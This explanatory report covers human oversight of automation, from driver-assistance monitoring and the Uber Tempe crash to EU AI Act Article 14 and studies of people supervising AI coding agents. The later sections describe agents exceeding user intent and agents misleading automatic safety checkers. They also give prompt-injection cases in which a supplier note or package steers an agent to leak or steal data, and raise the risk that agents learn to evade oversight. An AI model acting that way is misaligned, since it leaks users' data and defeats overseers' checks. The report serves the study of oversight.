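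The larger problem for a regulator deciding on driver monitoring is that these studies compare cars with and without automation, rather than automated cars with strong and weak monitoring. The Nissans and BMWs all date from 2013 to 2019 and required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Cicchino cites one study of GM's Super Cruise, which monitors drivers with a camera. That study also found no meaningful difference in crash risk between cars with and without the system.

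### Takeovers on ordinary roads

Crashes are rare, so researchers also study the far more common moments when a driver takes over in time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, collected with recorders based on the openpilot software. About two-thirds of the takeovers involved a carmaker's own assistance system. The paper analyses the 6,206 that remained after excluding turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

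Drivers acted before the system disengaged in 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, so many drivers notice trouble and intervene without being prompted.

The danger often grew after drivers took over. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

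A gap that keeps closing after the driver takes over does not prove that the driver reacted late. Drivers take over because the gap is closing, and braking takes a moment to reverse that, even for someone who has been driving by hand all along. The recordings show the road but not the driver's face, so nobody can check whether the drivers who left little margin had been looking away.

The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) did compare automated with manual driving. When a hazard developed, people using hands-off Level 2 automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than people driving manually and left a smaller margin. The researchers found only one difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, and thought it might be due to chance. As on the Volvo track, the delay seems to have come between seeing the hazard and responding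 to it.

### The Tempe crash

The people in these studies were volunteers or private owners, but Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to supervise one of its self-driving test cars, a modified Volvo XC90. On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Vasquez had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

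Video from inside the car showed the driver looking for long periods towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. Prosecutors said she was streaming a television show, FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment* reported. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never predicted that she would cross its path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, Fortune (2019) reported.

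Uber had a camera pointing at its operator, but nothing that alerted her or anyone else when she looked away. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the company could review its operators' behaviour after a drive but rarely did. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, according to Streetsblog USA. It also disabled Volvo's automatic braking while its own system was driving, because the two were incompatible.

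The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also faulted Herzberg for crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona for its weak supervision of testing.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to bring a criminal case against Uber, and later charged only Vasquez. Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

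### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

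The Tempe prosecution fits the part of her idea about blame. The NTSB divided responsibility among several parties, but only the operator got a criminal record. Uber had designed the job, removed the second person and seldom checked whether the remaining one was watching.

The part about control fits less well, because Vasquez had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Watching a television show is also a choice, unlike the gradual loss of attention that Bainbridge described. Someone paid to watch the road owes other people at least an effort to do so. If the law excused every inattentive supervisor because supervision is hard, it would remove one of the few incentives to try.

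A better example would be one of the drivers on the Volvo track who kept watching the road as instructed and still hit the obstacle. If the obstacle had been a person on a public road, most traffic laws would have held the driver responsible. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, a 2022 paper, suggests that the public might have blamed the driver too.

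The Tempe crash shows that prosecuting the supervisor does not change the working conditions. Vasquez pleaded guilty more than five years after the crash, whereas a real-time alert when she looked down would have cost Uber little and might have saved Herzberg.

### What measures of attention can establish

Monitoring clearly changes what drivers do. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel in the Volvo experiments, and Tesla drivers learned to answer alerts faster. It is less certain whether monitoring also makes drivers better at handling hazards.

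The best evidence that monitoring can improve supervision comes from a 2017 experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite. When drivers ignored visual reminders, the system made them hold the wheel, and more of them then intervened successfully when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. This is consistent with the Volvo result, because holding the wheel helps more against a drift than against an obstacle that the driver expects the car to avoid.

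How a car shares the steering with its driver may also matter. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* describes an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than the others to say they would take their hands off the wheel in demanding situations. But the survey measured what people said they would do, and the systems also differed in maker and in other ways, including whether they allowed hands-free driving.

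Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, treats a driver's readiness as several separate things. A driver may watch the road without understanding what is happening, or may understand it without intending to act or being able to handle the car. A gaze camera measures only where the eyes point. Asking the driver a question might test understanding, but Feng points out that the question itself changes what the driver does. A driver who looks up and answers "I'm ready" may have understood the situation or may just be complying.

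*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model meant to estimate a driver's state from how they steer and brake in the first seconds after a handover. In a study with 41 participants, the model predicted dangerous takeovers earlier than versions that did not adapt to the driver. It could help determine when a car should assist, but it works only after the driver has started to act, so it can't identify a supervisor who sees an obstacle and does nothing.

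None of these studies compares crashes in the same model of car with stricter and looser camera monitoring. A carmaker could do this by randomly assigning each half of its fleet a different warning setting, for example a first alert after three seconds of looking away or after the five seconds that Regulation 171 allows. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in crashes, the trial would need about 640 crashes in total. Only a large fleet would record that many in a reasonable time, but hard braking is far more common and could give an earlier indication. The trial should run longer than a month, because the drivers in Mueller's study were still changing their habits in the fourth week.

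## Legal requirements for human oversight of AI agents

The EU's AI Act uses the term "automation bias" for a tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, shown by the Volvo drivers who saw an obstacle and waited for the car to avoid it. Article 14 requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to help overseers stay aware of this tendency. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The technical standard meant to explain how to comply was still a draft.

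### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the EU published the final law on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The proposal listed five things an overseer should be able to do, and the final law kept all five with some changes.

The Commission wanted overseers to "fully understand" what a system can and cannot do. The final text requires them only to "properly understand" its relevant capabilities and limits, which is more realistic because even developers cannot fully explain how their models behave. Lawmakers also added a requirement that stopping a system leave it in a safe state.

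The larger change was to the duties of deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system in their work. The proposal mostly required them to follow the instructions of the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 26 of the final law, deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the support they need.

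### What an overseer must be able to do

The current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. If a company uses an agent to rank job applicants, the recruiter overseeing it must be able to:

- understand the agent's relevant abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly, for instance by rejecting everyone with a career break;
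- stay aware of the temptation to accept its rankings without checking them;
- interpret its output correctly, such as whether a score of 80 means a strong candidate or just a complete application;
- ignore, override or reverse a ranking, or decide not to use the agent at all;
- interrupt the agent with a stop button or something similar that halts it safely.

Providers can build human oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify a warning signal or a response time in seconds, whereas UN Regulation 157 does.

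Article 14 requires the provider to enable the recruiter to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", but not to guarantee that the recruiter will do them. If a recruiter accepts every ranking, that does not by itself show that the provider broke the law. The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five because people can know about a bias and still act on it. For example, some of Volvo's test drivers relied on the car despite warnings about its limits.

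Agents also make the duty to allow reversal harder to meet. A recruiter can correct a ranking before acting on it, but an agent that sends rejection letters by itself may finish before anyone presses the stop button. Article 14 does not expressly require a provider to make such actions reversible or to delay them until someone has checked them.

### The deployer's part

According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, carry out the oversight measures, check that the data it feeds in is relevant and representative, and suspend the system if it malfunctions or creates risks.

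This division of duties makes sense because the provider designs the stop button, while the employer decides how many applications a recruiter must check in an hour. Article 26 would hold an employer responsible for failings like Uber's poor supervision of its operator in Tempe, but only if the employer's system counts as high-risk.

Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and describe how they will oversee it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

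### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

The word "separately" matters because a second check helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each misses one false match in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. But if the second person sees the first person's verdict and goes along with it, the pair may still miss nearly one in five.

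EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the safeguard where mistakes do the most harm.

### Which agents the law covers

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's general definitions already cover them, so an agent falls under Article 14 only if it counts as high-risk. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

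Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. It can also qualify because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment and credit scoring. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the laws that apply to them and finds that an agent's legal position depends on where it works, what it does and whose rights it affects, rather than on how it is built.

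The European Commission's draft guidelines classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, and it may remain so even if a person makes the final decision. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that a hiring tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision. An employer therefore cannot avoid Article 14 just by adding an approval prompt.

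A general coding agent writes software, tests it and may deploy it. Nannini and colleagues list transparency duties for such agents, and cybersecurity law if the code goes into digital products, but do not classify them as high-risk. The oversight duty in Article 14 therefore would not normally apply, even though a coding agent might delete a company's database or take its website offline. The duty probably would not apply to the agent that removes duplicate customer records either.

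This gap exists because the Act focuses on sensitive uses. The law requires effective human oversight of an agent that ranks ten applicants for a summer job, but may not require it for one that can erase a million customer records. Annex III covers decisions that affect people's rights reasonably well, but it poorly identifies which agents can do expensive or irreversible damage.

### How an agent can become high-risk

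The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any task, unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

If the final guidelines keep this approach, the seller of a general office agent will have to meet Article 14 or exclude recruitment, credit decisions and other listed uses throughout its materials. A company that sells an agent only for programming is less likely to face this choice. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

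Customers can also change an agent's legal class. AAIF, a foundation for open agent software, gives the example of a document-summarising tool that a company connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. Under the draft guidelines, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties. An employee could make such a change with one sentence of instructions, without realising that it had legal consequences.

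Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for achieving a goal, may teach an agent to evade oversight, a danger that driver-assistance rules have not had to address. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage the risks of autonomous use. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. These rules may make the models inside agents safer, but they do not give an employee using a coding agent a right to effective oversight tools.

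### What the postponement was for

The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

According to the regulation, standards and other guidance were late, and member states had been slow to set up authorities to supervise the rules. Companies would have faced higher costs because they had to comply without knowing what compliance involved. The EU left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, and none of these reasons was an objection to human oversight itself.

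The European Commission first proposed that the duties start only once standards or other support were available. That would have protected companies from duties they had no way to test against, but it would also have let slow standards committees delay the law. The final version sets fixed dates and requires the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time. The duties will start on those dates even if the committees are late again.

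In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought time. She objects mainly to the Act's demands on high-risk systems, which she considers excessive. Her description of the changes fits Article 14 well, since the EU changed only its start date. But the delay could still be useful if companies get a workable test before December 2027.

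A longer delay was easier to justify for some of the five abilities than for others. There was no agreed way to test whether an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. The EU postponed that duty and the stop-button duty together, although testers can already check whether a stop button works.

The new duties will also not apply to every high-risk system from the start date. A provider that put a system on the market by the cut-off date can keep selling it without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. This exemption could last for years for a product that rarely changes. It may be short for agents, whose makers update them often, but that depends on whether authorities treat a new underlying AI model as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, according to the Commission's draft guidelines.

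### The standard that Article 14 still lacks

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the technical standards for high-risk systems. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements of the Act that it covers. Companies can use another method, but then they have to show that it meets those requirements.

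The request dates from May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. A Council of the EU document gives the next deadline as August 2026. The European Parliament's timeline gives it as August 2025, which is probably a mistake because the Commission issued the revised request only in June 2025. The standards bodies missed the second deadline too.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the development of standards (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Nannini and colleagues report that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a positive vote at the public comment stage.

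*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) describes the first finished standard, which covers quality management. The standard sets out how a provider should organise and document its work, but not how to design a stop button or help an overseer notice mistakes. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published the English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into three categories:

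- continuous monitoring, in which a person watches the system as it works;
- alert-triggered intervention, in which the system calls for a person when needed;
- retrospective review, in which a person checks the results afterwards.

The first two categories resemble the driver's role at Level 2 and Level 3. Retrospective review is of little use to a driver after a crash, but it may be the best way to oversee an agent whose work is easy to undo.

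The draft covers how quickly a person must react, overloaded overseers, safe shutdown, and the independence of people who check biometric matches. It also covers what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible, which is important for agents that complete many steps before a person can read the first.

The draft also includes a clause on testing for automation bias, but the clause is less than a page long, so it can hardly contain a procedure as detailed as the EU's distraction test. Providers will probably have to design much of the test themselves.

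The quality-management standard took about nine months to go from the end of public comments to legal effect. At a similar pace, the oversight standard would take effect around July 2027, leaving companies about five months before the first duties begin. That may be enough time to write new instructions, but it is little time to redesign a system, test it on real overseers and correct the faults. The standard could also take longer if the comments lead to major changes.

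Outsiders have struggled to follow this work. Confidentiality rules prevented Nannini and colleagues from citing the wording of most drafts in early 2026, and DIN sells copies of the oversight draft from €105.20. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness on 27 November. Openness matters because people who supervise AI systems at work know which alerts they ignore and why, but they are unlikely to sit on a standards committee.

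Companies can meanwhile consult a guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also drafted guidance, which DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists as open for comment until February 2026. Neither gives a company the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised European standard.

### Checklists or experiments

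Even a finished standard has to specify what counts as evidence of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklist audits with studies that observe whether real overseers catch a system's mistakes.

A checklist might ask whether the company has trained the overseer, warned them about automation bias and provided a stop button. It is cheap, and small companies can use it without hiring psychologists. But a company can meet every requirement on the list and still have an overseer who misses most errors. Volvo's test drivers had training and controls that would have passed a similar checklist.

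Longer checklists do not solve this problem. Langer and colleagues point out that an auditor could keep adding items about the overseer's skills, working hours and job design without ever completing the list. Without concrete standards, a company could also defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best available.

In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed errors, stepped in when necessary and overrode bad decisions correctly. Researchers could also compare different screens, explanations or working conditions. Such experiments measure what the law is meant to achieve, but Langer and colleagues warn that they take money and expertise, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody has settled how often a company should repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

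Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of a recruitment agent's mistakes a team of recruiters will catch. If the agent makes a serious mistake with one application in 100, the recruiters must check about 5,000 applications to come across 50 mistakes. At three minutes each, that takes 250 hours. If they catch 40 of the 50, their measured success rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 per cent.

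The auditor could shorten the test to 500 applications and 25 hours by planting a mistake in one of every ten. But recruiters who keep finding mistakes will probably stay alert, whereas in ordinary work they might see dozens of sound rankings in a row. The shorter test would therefore probably make oversight look better than it is. Volvo's experiment avoided this problem by putting a long faultless drive before the obstacle.

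Some mistakes are also hard to define. An auditor who plants an application with the wrong qualification knows what the recruiter should do, but experts may disagree about whether a ranking was wrong, because fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by requiring an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result.

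The suggestion is sensible, but it would be better to require an experiment based on the agent's risk than on an unclear checklist result, because the worry is an overseer who passes every item and still approves everything. A checklist may be enough for an agent whose mistakes are easy to correct, but a provider whose agent can reject thousands of applicants should have to show that people catch its errors. Large providers could run the experiment once for each common type of workplace and share the results with smaller customers.

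### Rules outside the European Union

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a model governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do, to require human approval at important points, such as before the agent makes a payment or permanently deletes data, and to audit whether the oversight works. The framework covers the coding agent, which Article 14 does not normally cover, but it is voluntary.

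The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026. Its early work focused on security and on how an agent proves its identity and permissions. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

California regulates automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses that were already automating these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. California and New York have also passed laws for developers of the most powerful AI models, but those laws cover the developers' own safety practices, not the tools users need to supervise agents.

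| Instrument | Binding? | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 | A result: people able to oversee the system; a two-person process for biometric matches |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | A process: approval points and audits of oversight |
| NIST's agent standards work | No | Technical standards, at first on security and identity |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Yes | A process: notices, opt-outs or appeals, and a definition of real human review |
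| California and New York laws on frontier developers | Yes | Reports: published safety plans and incident reports |

None of these instruments prescribes a common signal for an agent that needs help, or a minimum time for a person to respond.

California's rules on automated decisions apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, so a business can avoid them by involving a person. That person must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. In the EU, a recruitment agent can still be classified as high-risk even with such a reviewer.

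The Californian approach rewards companies for giving reviewers real authority, but also for claiming to have done so. A company whose recruiter approves every ranking within seconds has a reason to describe this as human involvement. To challenge that claim, the regulator would need evidence of how the recruiter works, such as how long they spend on each application and what share of rankings they change.

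## How people supervise AI agents in practice

Anthropic already collects the kind of evidence a Californian regulator would need to judge whether people are really reviewing what an AI agent does. It records how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, respond when the agent asks for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, which the company gave as a reason to show fewer of them. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have used an automatic checker by default. The change came more than a year before the first of Article 14's oversight duties takes effect.

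### The controls a programmer has

Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so coding agents have the best-documented controls. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a faulty checkout page. Apart from answering approval prompts, watching a live log and interrupting the agent, the programmer can supervise the work in these ways:

- **Plan review:** The agent describes what it intends to do, and the programmer accepts the plan or sends it back.
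- **Permission lists:** The programmer names commands that the agent may run without asking, such as one that tidies the layout of code.
- **Undo:** Version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code, lets the programmer restore what the agent changed. It cannot bring back a deleted customer database.

Developers combine these controls differently. OpenAI relies heavily on a sandbox, a closed-off area in which its agent Codex can work freely. In March 2026, one of the standard settings let Codex edit files and run commands in the project folder but made it ask before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Claude Code's default was stricter, requiring it to ask before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this default prevented users from starting a large task and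 walking away.

Many users bypassed the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any command, and another 43 per cent have rules such as one allowing any command that starts with "python", which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

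### From prompts to automatic checkers

Anthropic released its checker, auto mode, as a preview in March 2026. OpenAI followed in April with a similar feature for Codex, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). By June, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, had turned on its own version by default for new users (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps. If a law passed in early 2026 had required a prompt before every command, it would have kept a default that Anthropic dropped within months.

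Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode checks an agent's actions. The agent may read and search files without a check, and may also edit files inside the project, because version control can reverse the changes. A separate AI model checks almost everything else. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reviews more carefully only the actions it would block. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person makes the decisions again.

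OpenAI's illustrative figures from its own staff show that few decisions reach a person when a checker reviews them first. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under the old system, but the checker approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

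Checkers make mistakes too. When Anthropic tested an early version of its checker on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the checker would be "arguably a regression". Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could mislead OpenAI's checker into approving commands. They also warn that it offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

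### What a high approval rate can show

A careful reviewer could easily approve more than 97 per cent of prompts, so a rate that high does not prove carelessness. If two prompts in every 1,000 are dangerous, someone who reads them all and refuses only those two will approve 99.8 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for someone who approves everything without reading. OpenAI's checker approves about 99 per cent of the requests it reviews, but it refused 90 per cent of test actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

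Claude Code's users also reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, so people evidently object when the agent asks them something substantial. But plans are easier to disagree with, since a programmer may reject one just because they prefer another approach.

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

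This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm their own files. Those who had already seen 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to justify a product change and sells an agent that is more useful when it stops less often.

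Anthropic's data from real work suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

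In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that people tire of approving actions and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wants more outside confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to install a second package, which then steals data. The installation command would look like an ordinary part of the job.

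### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at what people do as they get used to an agent. It draws on Claude Code sessions and on 998,481 actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user stops it.

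Anthropic reads this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate alone cannot show whether they intervene at the right moments. In 32 per cent of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in 17 per cent they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The drivers in Mueller's study learned to answer reminders faster without paying more attention, so a change in how people use a control is weak evidence of better supervision.

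Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions resemble Level 3 takeover requests and have the same weakness, because an agent that doesn't recognise its mistake won't ask about it.

Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of actions by agents other companies had built, and that only 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible. Claude made those classifications itself, and Anthropic could not see what happened in its customers' own systems. The study covers only one company's models, and outside researchers cannot easily repeat it because the companies hold the records.

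### Experiments on catching an agent's mistakes

Academic researchers have run smaller experiments that do not depend on a company's records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In its example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are both fine, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

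The researchers showed 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
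| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when they had better information, though it took longer to read and they refused slightly more safe requests. The summary's advantage over the log could be due to chance, since the plausible range after adjustment runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved about one in four unsafe requests. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take a person more than six and a half hours to review.

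With the simplest screen, volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' academic experiment refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's study. The studies differed in their tasks and participants, and also in how often danger appeared. Half the requests in the academic experiment were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to real work.

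Checking an agent's finished work takes longer than approving an action, which takes seconds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people use a coding agent to write short Python functions. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that code could pass those tests and still be wrong.

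Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

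An obvious mistake made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task with an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These groups are small, but the pattern suggests that planting an occasional error to keep reviewers alert might work only for a short time.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for signs of good supervision that a computer could detect. Participants who caught a mistake spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it. A tool that treated keystrokes as proof of attention would have favoured those who missed the mistake. Eye movements gave no reliable sign either.

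How an interface summarises an agent's work may also matter. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested three kinds of summary on 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart, which focused most on the agent's process, and the most with a design called Specification. The study is too small to settle which design is best, but it suggests that showing more of the process is not enough.

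### What scientists need to see

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, looks at how people supervise AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there give agents ordinary research tasks and examine the results, logs and failures afterwards.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed how it had reached the answer. With another group of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong result.

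From such cases, Passi and Singh identify four things that effective oversight needs:

- **Knowledge:** understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** seeing enough of its steps and assumptions to judge them.
- **Control:** setting limits on its tools, data and actions.
- **Intervention:** stopping or correcting it in time.

Some argue that developers concentrate on ways to intervene because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. A stop button is little help if the user doesn't have that account and can't tell when to press it.

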